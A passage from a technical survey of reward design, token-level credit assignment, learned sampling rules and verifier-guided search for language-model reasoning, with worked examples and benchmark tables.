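SWAP also penalises long responses. If a response has length $L$ and the median correct response in its group has length $L_{\text{target}}$, the total penalty is $(L - L_{\text{target}})/L_{\text{target}}$, or zero if the response is no longer than the median. Each step's share is proportional to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $g_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\tau$ at 1 and a response 50% longer than the median, the detour would receive 0.24 of the 0.5 penalty, the repetition 0.17, and the two calculations 0.04 each. SWAP gives each token credit for its own step and the later ones. In correct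 responses only, it adds this credit to GRPO's outcome advantage with a weight of 0.3.

On six benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Step credit only | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Answer reward, length penalty on the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Answer reward and step credit | 45.7% | 6,613 |
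| The same, with the length penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| SWAP | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Step credit alone made the model worse, so it has to be combined with the answer reward. Directing the length penalty at unhelpful steps saved about a fifth of the tokens without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 57.8% to 59.5% with half as many tokens. On a 14-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4%, while SWAP reached 77.6% with 4,324 tokens per response instead of 6,975. Nearly all the accuracy gain on that model therefore came from the answer reward, while the step signal shortened the reasoning.

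Accuracy on MATH-500 also depended on how the reasoning was divided into steps. It was 86.5% with blocks of about 350 tokens, 84.4% with cuts at line breaks and 79.3% with cuts between sentences. Fixed-size blocks have another advantage over paragraphs, because a model can't reduce their number by merging steps into one paragraph. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalised correct responses for having more paragraphs than the shortest correct one in the group. The model first dropped redundant steps and then began merging several steps into one paragraph, so the researchers stopped training when responses no longer got shorter.

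### Useful steps and hints

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also reports a deletion test, which the attention studies lacked, and the results show that its score picks out steps that help the model. The researchers took 570 correct chains, deleted one late step, let the model write a new continuation, and compared steps of similar length and position. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when they deleted a high-scoring step, 5.5 when they deleted a random one and 1.3 when they deleted a low-scoring one.

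Answer likelihood measures how likely the model is to state the answer immediately, rather than how often its continuations succeed. If a step sets up the right equation but leaves a long calculation, eight continuations might all succeed while the likelihood of the answer hardly moves. The later step that finishes the calculation then gets the credit. However, answer likelihood takes little compute. SWAP uses at most 25 steps, so it needs up to 26 short evaluations of the answer's likelihood, whereas eight continuations per step would require up to 200 completions.

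A step can also make the answer more likely by hinting at it instead of deriving it. If the model writes "a baker's dozen each sounds about right", the probability of 13 rises although the model has calculated nothing. The model doesn't see the reference answer while it writes, so the hint must come from a guess or from memory. Small models have often memorised the answers to training problems, and this reward would encourage them to reveal those answers early in their reasoning. The deletion test can't rule this out, because deleting a good hint would also lower accuracy.

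The chain with two cancelling mistakes is also a problem for this method. The probability of 13 would probably stay low after 4 × 12 = 46. It would then jump after 46 − 9 = 39, so the false subtraction would get most of the credit.

### Likelihood as the whole reward

Some questions have a reference answer that no program can compare with the model's own, such as a written proof. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested likelihood as a substitute for the check. The model writes a chain $z$, and the reward for the whole chain is

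$$R(z) = \ln p_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The trainer doesn't have to sample an answer. Because the reward depends on the model's parameters, the training gradient has two parts. One makes chains with a high reward more likely, and the other trains the model to write the reference answer after the chain, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

An earlier method, VeriFree, uses the probability instead of its logarithm. This equals the chance that a sampled answer would match the reference exactly, so on average it gives the same reward as an exact-match check, with less noise. It works for short answers but fails for long ones. Suppose each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.30 after one chain and 0.35 after a better chain. The proof's probability is below $10^{-90}$ in both cases, so both rewards are practically zero. Their natural logarithms are −241 and −210, a difference that is easy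 to learn from.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with short answers, using an answer check, log-probability or probability as the reward. With greedy decoding, the three rewards did about equally well. On the MATH benchmark, the Qwen model got 55.9% right after training with the answer check, 56.8% with log-probability and 56.5% with probability. With sampling at temperature 1, log-probability scored 7 to 13 points below the answer check across the four combinations of model and dataset.

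The logarithm explains this gap. Raising the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to a probability reward but 2.3 to a log-probability reward. A model trained on the logarithm therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which makes it less confident when it is wrong but also more likely to sample a wrong answer.

On tasks with no checker, training with the log-probability reward eliminated the reasoning. On proofs, the Llama model's chains shrank from 474 tokens to 9, most of them formatting. The model then predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a model fine-tuned on those proofs with no chain of thought. With VeriFree's reward, the model kept its chains but learned almost nothing.

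Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the collapse began because the models, even before training, gave the reference a higher likelihood after shorter chains. Penalties that kept the chains long made the predictions worse. Another group eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, but trained for roughly ten times as long. With ordinary amounts of training, answer likelihood is a reasonable reward for short answers that a program can already check, but it has not yet produced useful reasoning on the open-ended tasks that most need a new signal.

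### Training on uncertain tokens

Token entropy, $H_t$, applies the entropy formula from CAGSR's focus term to the probabilities of the possible next tokens instead of attention weights. It is high where the model is unsure what to write. After "4 boxes of 12 make 48 pens.", a model might give "Giving" a probability of 0.4, "She" 0.3, "Now" 0.2 and "Wait" 0.1, for an entropy of 1.28 nats. After "48 − 9 =", it might give 39 a probability of 0.95 and 41 the remaining 0.05, for an entropy of 0.20 nats.

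Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote on olympiad qualifier problems. Over half were below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", where the reasoning can take a new direction. The most certain were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The researchers call the uncertain ones forking tokens. (They also tried a higher temperature at these tokens alone, which belongs with sampling rules.)

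They then trained models with DAPO but used only the gradients of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Every token of a response still had the same advantage, which came from the answer check. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |
| 14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
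| 32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, training on the other 80% of tokens did much worse than training on all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the uncertain tokens keep the model exploring, and that larger models benefit more from exploration. Responses also got longer at every model size, which may explain part of the gain. There is little evidence outside the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B solved about 1% of the training problems and needed fine-tuning on a Qwen model's solutions before reinforcement learning would work. Training on forking tokens still scored higher, but both runs scored so low that the researchers find the result less convincing.

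*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a reason why confident tokens might deserve little credit. If the model almost always writes the same token at some point, learning whether the response succeeded can't, on average, change the estimated probabilities of the tokens there by much. The paper still favours gradually increasing weights over a cut-off at 20%.

This holds only on average. In the subtraction example, the model writes 39 in 95% of chains, and that token hardly affects whether they succeed. In the other 5% it writes 41, which causes the failure. The entropy at that position is 0.20, far below the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth, so training only on forking tokens would ignore the mistake and penalise the "Giving" and "Now" around it.

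### Challenges to the 20% rule

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, reran the rule on smaller and older models, with GRPO and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They compared it with their own method, which also considers how likely the written token was. Their relative surprisal index for a token $o_t$ is

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})}{H_t}$$

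The index is close to 1 for a predictable token and far below zero for one that is much less likely than the entropy would suggest. Training keeps only the tokens in a middle range. Average accuracy over six years' worth of AIME and AMC contest papers was:

| Base model | GRPO | Top 20% by entropy | Middle range of RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.2% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| 3B | 18.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% |
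| 7B | 29.1% | 29.9% | 31.2% |

The 20% rule does slightly worse than plain GRPO on the two smaller models and slightly better on the largest. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences under a point mean little, but the results fit the finding that small models gain little from the rule. The advantage of Lv and colleagues' own method depends on its settings. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points with an upper limit of 0.8 and 0.1 points with a limit of 0.9, in a comparison that used the same contests as the main results.

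The range for the 7-billion-parameter model is −6 to 0.8. In the subtraction example, the method therefore trains on the correct 39, which has an index of 0.74, and excludes the incorrect 41, which has an index of about −14. It can still discourage the error by reinforcing 39 in correct chains, but it never penalises 41 directly.

Entropy can also be high where the model is choosing between two wordings rather than two lines of reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's". It tests suspected forks by substituting the alternative token and letting the model continue, which requires extra sampling. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the tokens that planned the solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

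Even so, uncertain tokens influence the answer more than confident ones do. *EP-GRPO* (2026) randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in finished chains. Replacing the most uncertain tokens lowered accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the most confident ones. In distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, *TIP* (2026) trained on only the half of the tokens where the student was least certain. On most benchmarks, this worked as well as or better than training on all of them. Keeping fewer tokens often hurt performance, because it removed tokens on which the student was confident but the teacher disagreed.

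### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Likelihood and entropy methods still use the correct answer somewhere. Other methods dispense with it and reward the model for being sure. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), replaces the answer reward in GRPO with self-certainty, the average distance between the model's next-token distribution and a uniform one:

$$R = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\left(U \,\|\, p_t\right)$$

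where $U$ gives every vocabulary entry the same probability, $p_t$ is the model's distribution at token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two match. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a self-certainty of 2.08. The value is the same whether the favoured token is 39 or 41.

With majority voting, the trainer instead samples a group of responses and gives a reward of 1 to those whose final answer is the most common. Suppose that, of eight attempts at the pens problem, two correctly answer 13, four make the same slip and answer 14, and two give other answers. GRPO then gives the four chains that answered 14 an advantage of +1 and the two correct ones −1.

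Both are response-level rewards. As Yang and colleagues point out, they are useful only as long as confidence and correctness go together.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, majority voting matched training on the correct answers, and sometimes beat it, on three competition benchmarks. Then the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings across five such rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

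| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Low entropy, averaged over tokens | Repetitive text |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. Multiplying probabilities favours short responses, just as multiplying step scores does. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but a model can lower its average entropy by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

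Confidence rewards shortened programming responses even more. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), every certainty reward cut responses from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under ordinary GRPO. Under the certainty rewards, repetition rose at least seventeenfold, and the models became more certain without getting better at solving problems.

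### How confidence entrenches errors

A short calculation shows why these rewards can't correct a wrong majority. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the best possible response to the majority-vote reward is a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each such update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the wrong answer, 14, starts with a probability of 0.50, it rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 in three updates. The correct answer, 13, starts at 0.25 and falls to about 0.02. Real updates move the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way each time. He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, provided that each update raises it and the majority never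 changes. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

The early gains have the same cause. If 13 had been the majority answer, the same updates would have made the model answer correctly nearly every time. On its training problems, the model can therefore become at most as accurate as a majority vote over its original answers. Accuracy suffers most on hard problems, because their correct solutions are rare. Bu and colleagues proved that even rewards for correct answers can make a model stop producing rare solutions, and a majority vote penalises those solutions.

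To observe this, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Yet the model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on only 32 or 128 problems, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Scores on competition benchmarks rose even when the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems. The reward can't have taught the model to solve those problems, so it must have improved something more general. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such early gains to learning the expected answer format. They think a small set changes the model too little to damage its reasoning, which would make these rewards suitable for adapting a model to one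 small batch of questions.

Larger training sets need a source of information besides confidence. Yang and colleagues describe EVOL-RL, which combines majority voting with a reward for responses that differ in meaning from the rest, to slow the collapse. He and colleagues instead had models check their own work on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value, which is much easier to check than to find. At first some wrong answers passed the model's own checks, and around step 200 those checks became less accurate. They then recovered, and the model's true accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-trained version rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

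## Adjusting how tokens are sampled during a chain

All the training methods described so far change the decoding policy, the probabilities that a model gives to the next token. A developer can also leave those probabilities alone and change the sampling rule, which uses them to pick a token. Most software uses one rule for a whole chain. Some systems from 2026 adjust the rule at every token, and search methods sample several versions of a step and continue from the ones a scorer rates highest.

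### Temperature and top-p

If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ picks that token with probability

$$\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Dividing by $\tau$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/\tau$. In the earlier subtraction example, the model gave 39 a probability of 0.95 and 41 a probability of 0.05, which makes the odds 19 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 361 to 1, and 41 appears about 0.3% of the time. At 1.5 they fall to about 7 to 1, and 41 appears about 12% of the time.

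Top-p removes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, 39 reaches the threshold on its own, so 41 can't appear. At the start of a sentence, where the model gave "Giving" 0.4, "She" 0.3, "Now" 0.2 and "Wait" 0.1, the same setting keeps all four words. Top-p therefore allows more variety where the model is less sure, but the cutoff is abrupt. If 39 had a probability of 0.94, 41 would keep its full probability of 0.06. Of two related rules, top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, and min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

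Small risks add up over a long chain. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of sampling a wrong token at each of 200 positions. If the risks are independent and the model never recovers from an error, only $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, of chains succeed. With a risk of 0.1% per position, 82% succeed. If there is one bad alternative at each position, lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.56 reduces the risk from 2% to 0.1%.

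The same temperature also reduces useful variety. At the start of the sentence, it lowers the probability of "Wait" from 10% to about 4%. If "Wait" begins the only line of reasoning that catches an earlier mistake, the chance that at least one of eight chains includes it falls from 57% to 30%. Greedy decoding would produce the same chain eight times, always without that line of reasoning. In training, eight identical chains would give GRPO no signal to learn from.

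### Three learned sampling rules

A fixed temperature is a compromise between calculations, where randomness only adds mistakes, and choices of approach, where randomness helps. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept the language model frozen and trained a small network to choose the sampling rule at each token. Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) also kept the model frozen in *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model and its temperature setting together.

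| System | Input at each token | Options | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Hidden state; number of tokens left | Greedy decoding, or a temperature of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.25 | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Average hidden state; 50 highest raw scores; length so far; entropy | Temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and top-p from 0.8 to 1.0 | Quality score for a summary |
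| Zhou and colleagues | Hidden state; previous temperature | Keep the temperature, or draw a new one from 0.6 to 1.5 | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 |

Su and colleagues report the largest gain in reasoning. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model got 72.1% right with greedy decoding, the best fixed choice among the four options, and 82.3% with the trained network. When the network wasn't given the number of remaining tokens, the gain fell from 10.2 points to 5.9. A network that received only the entropy of the next token did no better than a fixed rule, so the hidden state must contain other information about when randomness helps. A network that chose one sampling rule for the whole response gained only about 2 points.

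The 10-point gain is surprisingly large. In the same paper, the best fixed rule solved 77.1% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, so the network did better with one attempt than the fixed rule did with eight. Yet the network chose the best fixed option at most tokens, and Su and colleagues looked for a simple pattern in the exceptions but found none. Another group should reproduce the result before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

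Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their sampler on summaries, so their results provide little evidence about chains of thought. The reward favours summaries that share wording with a reference summary and use the source's longer words, and it penalises the wrong length, repetition and a missing final full stop. On summaries of book chapters, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.147 with greedy decoding, 0.212 at a fixed temperature of 0.3, and 0.277 with the learned sampler.

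These averages use the same reward that trained the sampler. When the reward measured only overlap in wording with the reference, the learned sampler scored 0.169 on scientific articles and the fixed temperature scored 0.170. In two of the six main runs, the reward fell during training, but the sampler still beat both baselines. Part of its lead may therefore come from using higher temperatures than the baselines did. A baseline with a fixed temperature of about 0.7, the middle of the sampler's range, would have tested this.

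### Temperature learned together with the model

At each token, Zhou and colleagues' method first determines whether to change the temperature. If so, it draws a new one from a distribution whose shape depends on the hidden state. The model then samples a token at that temperature. GRPO training alternates between updating the model's token probabilities with the recorded temperatures fixed and updating the temperature choices with the tokens fixed.

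They trained two base models on 7,500 competition problems, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. Accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Temperature | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |
| Falls from 1.2 to 0.1 along each response | 29.4% | 39.7% |
| Learned | 30.5% | 40.9% |

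The learned temperature beat the best alternative by 1.1 and 1.3 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the extra network added 0.12% to the parameter count and training took about 13% longer. Late in training, responses were 30–40% longer than with a fixed temperature, which may explain part of the gain. Zhou and colleagues interpret the added length as deeper thinking but did not test the method with length held constant.

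The learned temperatures were higher at uncertain points where the reasoning could change direction, with some of the highest values at words such as "assume", "consider" and "different". They were lower during numerical calculation and while the model wrote its final answer. Harder problems got higher temperatures on average. In the pens problem, this would mean more randomness at "Giving" or "Wait" and less at 39. Nobody programmed this pattern, which resembles the earlier finding about forking tokens.

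### The reward still comes at the end

These sampling rules have the same credit problem as the models they control. Zhou and colleagues give every temperature choice in a response the same advantage, based on the final answer. Suppose two of eight attempts at the pens problem succeed, and one of them used a temperature of 1.5 at the subtraction but happened to write 39 anyway. That risky choice gets an advantage of +1.73, while a sensible low temperature at the multiplication in a failed chain gets −0.58.

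Randomness makes credit even harder to assign, because a bad temperature often does no harm. The model writes the correct 39 about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1.5 and about 99% of the time at 0.6. If the rest of the chain succeeds half the time, the lower temperature raises the overall success rate from about 44% to 50%. Roughly 600 chains at each temperature would be needed for this difference to reach twice its standard error, and each chain contains hundreds of such choices.

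The experiments show signs of this noise. When Zhou and colleagues drew a new temperature at every token, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 49.4% with one temperature per response. Allowing the method to keep its current temperature raised the average to 50.8%, probably because the method then had fewer choices to credit.

Su and colleagues could not get stable training until they removed questions with very rare or noisy rewards. They also excluded tokens where the model gave one option a probability above 0.95. This filter leaves out the positions in the opening calculation, where a 2% risk of a fatal token adds up over the chain. The network still chooses a temperature at those positions, but it has to generalise from positions where the model was less certain.

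Bhardwaj and colleagues use PPO with a value network instead of one shared advantage. They discount rewards by 1% per token, which shrinks a final reward to about 13% of its size for a choice made 200 tokens earlier. This gives early choices less credit regardless of how much they mattered. None of the three systems uses a step signal to train its sampling rule.

### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search

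A step scorer can instead guide sampling. The simplest method is best-of-N, which uses the scorer only to choose among complete chains. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the chains that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Both methods use compute to finish every chain, even one that went wrong in its first sentence.

Beam search drops weak chains earlier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes $K$ candidates for the next step and the scorer ranks the resulting partial chains. The search keeps the best $b$, and the model writes $K/b$ new steps after each. With $K = 8$ and $b = 2$, the model might begin the pens problem with the correct product in six candidates and 4 × 12 = 46 in the other two. If the scorer ranks two correct candidates highest, the model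 writes four versions of the subtraction after each and does not continue the chains with the wrong product.

A beam can't return to a chain that it has dropped, but tree search can. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Tree of Thoughts as the clearest example. It alternates between generating possible next thoughts and evaluating which to expand. Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, also tries out continuations and uses their results to decide where to look next. A common rule selects the branch with the highest value of

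$$V + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $V$ is the branch's average result so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.6 after eight visits and another has 0.5 after two. With $c$ at 0.5, their values are 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the second branch even though its average is lower.

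### A comparison at equal compute

A fair comparison has to count the scorer's computation as well as the model's. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to generate chains and a 7-billion-parameter model to score them. At about two operations per parameter, each token takes 3 billion operations to generate and 14 billion to score. Generating 25 chains for a MATH problem produces about 14,800 tokens, so generation takes 45 trillion operations and scoring takes another 208 trillion.

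The token and compute figures below are for MATH. The last column averages accuracy over MATH and four other benchmarks, which cover olympiad problems, science, common sense and logic puzzles.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Trillion operations | MATH | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 587 | 2 | 70.6% | 47.9% |
| Majority vote, 25 chains | 14,778 | 45 | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote, 25 chains | 14,791 | 253 | 80.5% | 59.4% |
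| Beam search, scored on validity | 19,837 | 339 | 77.4% | 46.0% |
| Beam search, scored on future success | 12,337 | 211 | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| Guided sampling and majority vote | 13,839 | 265 | 81.2% | 61.9% |

At about 250 trillion operations, weighted voting and guided sampling differ by only 0.7 points on MATH. Beam search with future-success scores comes close to both with somewhat less compute. The compute used for weighted voting is also enough for a plain majority vote over about 140 chains. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test that many, but going from 5 to 25 chains added only 1.3 points on MATH.

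The choice of method matters more outside mathematics. Beam search guided by validity scores did worse on average than generating a single chain, including on science questions, where it got 44.8% right compared with 56.0%. Its scorer was trained on mathematics, and a validity scorer can also give high scores to valid steps that make no progress, such as restatements.

Guided sampling, which Fadeeva and colleagues propose, accepts steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. The model writes one candidate step at a time, and the method accepts it with probability $(VQ)^{\alpha}$, where $V$ is the scorer's estimate that the step is valid, $Q$ is the estimated chance of a correct final answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much to trust the scores. Suppose $VQ$ is 0.72 for the correct subtraction and 0.42 for the faulty one. With $\alpha$ at 1, the correct step is 1.7 times as likely to be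 accepted, and with $\alpha$ at 5 it is about 15 times as likely. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected candidates at random, again favouring higher scores. It writes five chains and takes a majority vote, so a scorer's mistake affects some chains but not all of them.

### How wide search finds the scorer's mistakes

A wider search gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a scorer gives correct subtractions 0.90 but gives the mistaken addition 48 + 9 = 57 a score of 0.97. If the model writes that error in 2% of samples, the highest-scoring of 4 samples is the error 8% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 64 is the error 73% of the time. The model is as good at subtraction as before, but a larger set of samples is more likely to include the error that the scorer overrates. Training a model on step scores exposes the scorer's mistakes in a similar way.

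Random noise can also mislead a search. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, assume that one of $n$ candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$, and that the scorer adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate then gets a bonus of about $\sigma \sqrt{2 \ln (n-1)}$ just for being the luckiest of many. This bonus exceeds the real difference in quality when $n$ passes

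$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is between two and three candidates when the noise is as large as the quality gap, about 8 when it is half the gap, and about 91 when it is a third. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore makes a much wider search worthwhile.

The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the model writes. If a constant share of the candidates is correct, some correct ones get lucky scores too, and with this kind of noise a wider search picks a correct candidate more often. Noise alone is therefore a weak explanation for searches that get worse as they widen, and repeated errors like the overrated 57 are a better one.

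The scorer made a large difference in experiments by Dalal and colleagues, who ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, keeping up to four chains and generating four continuations of each. When they scored chains by the model's confidence in its own text, the widest search lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, and left a third unchanged. With a step scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Their resources limited the beam to four chains, so they did not reach a width at which the trained scorer began to lower accuracy.

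Yu and colleagues found such a reversal, using 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished chain is correct. On grade-school problems, beam search with a step scorer led independent sampling by more than 20 points when each method finished one chain, but trailed it by about 5 points at 32 chains. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 chains. They also found that in 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by estimates of future success, the model had written a partial chain that could still lead to the right answer, but the scorer had rejected every such chain at some step.

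Coverage overstates the benefit of independent sampling, because the correct chain must still be picked from the 32. But each finished chain in the beam search took more compute, since the model wrote eight candidates for every one it kept. Beam search's disadvantage was also largest on hard problems and on difficulty levels missing from the scorer's training data, where a search would be most useful.

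The scorer must also suit the model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a scorer trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset and those of their own PaLM 2 models, so they trained a new scorer on continuations from their own model.

Some methods replace the search with gradients. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes a draft, calculates which changes to the raw token scores would raise a reward model's score, and samples the next token from the adjusted scores. It needs about 10% to 40% fewer model calls than strong baselines. Following gradients can exploit the reward model's errors even faster than sampling does, so the method also penalises text to which the language model assigns a low probability. It keeps a changed token only if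 the completed response gets a higher reward, but the same reward model calculates that reward.

### Search and long single chains

A model trained to write long chains does some of this searching in its own text. It can try an approach, detect a problem, write "wait" and start again without a separate scorer. In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* raised the question of whether further training could improve a model's first attempt so much that search at answer time would no longer help.

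Early results for search were encouraging. Snell and colleagues matched the search method to each question's difficulty and reached the same accuracy as best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute. Setlur and colleagues found that beam search with their progress scores was 5 to 10 times as compute-efficient as best-of-128 with a scorer of final answers. In February 2025, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reported that a 7-billion-parameter model with well-chosen search beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two leading long-chain models of the time, on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The best search method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the problem's difficulty, so the same method may not work as well elsewhere.

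Other comparisons from 2025 favoured longer reasoning. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) states that best-of-N and voting are simple and work with any model, but typically gain less accuracy than other approaches for the same compute. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that sequential refinement of an answer beat parallel voting at equal compute on several open model families, but it did not test search with step scores. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, December 2025) compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was best for every model and difficulty level.

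As of August 2026, the two main bottlenecks in tree search were still the compute it needs and the quality of the scores that guide it, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). Long chains make both worse. A beam search that writes 25 candidates for every step of an 8,450-token chain would generate about 211,000 tokens. If each sentence is a step, the search would also have to stop about 400 times to compare scores, and a scoring error at any of those points could eliminate every good chain.

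Voting over complete long chains avoids both the pauses and the step scorer, and it raised R1-Zero's already high score on AIME 2024.
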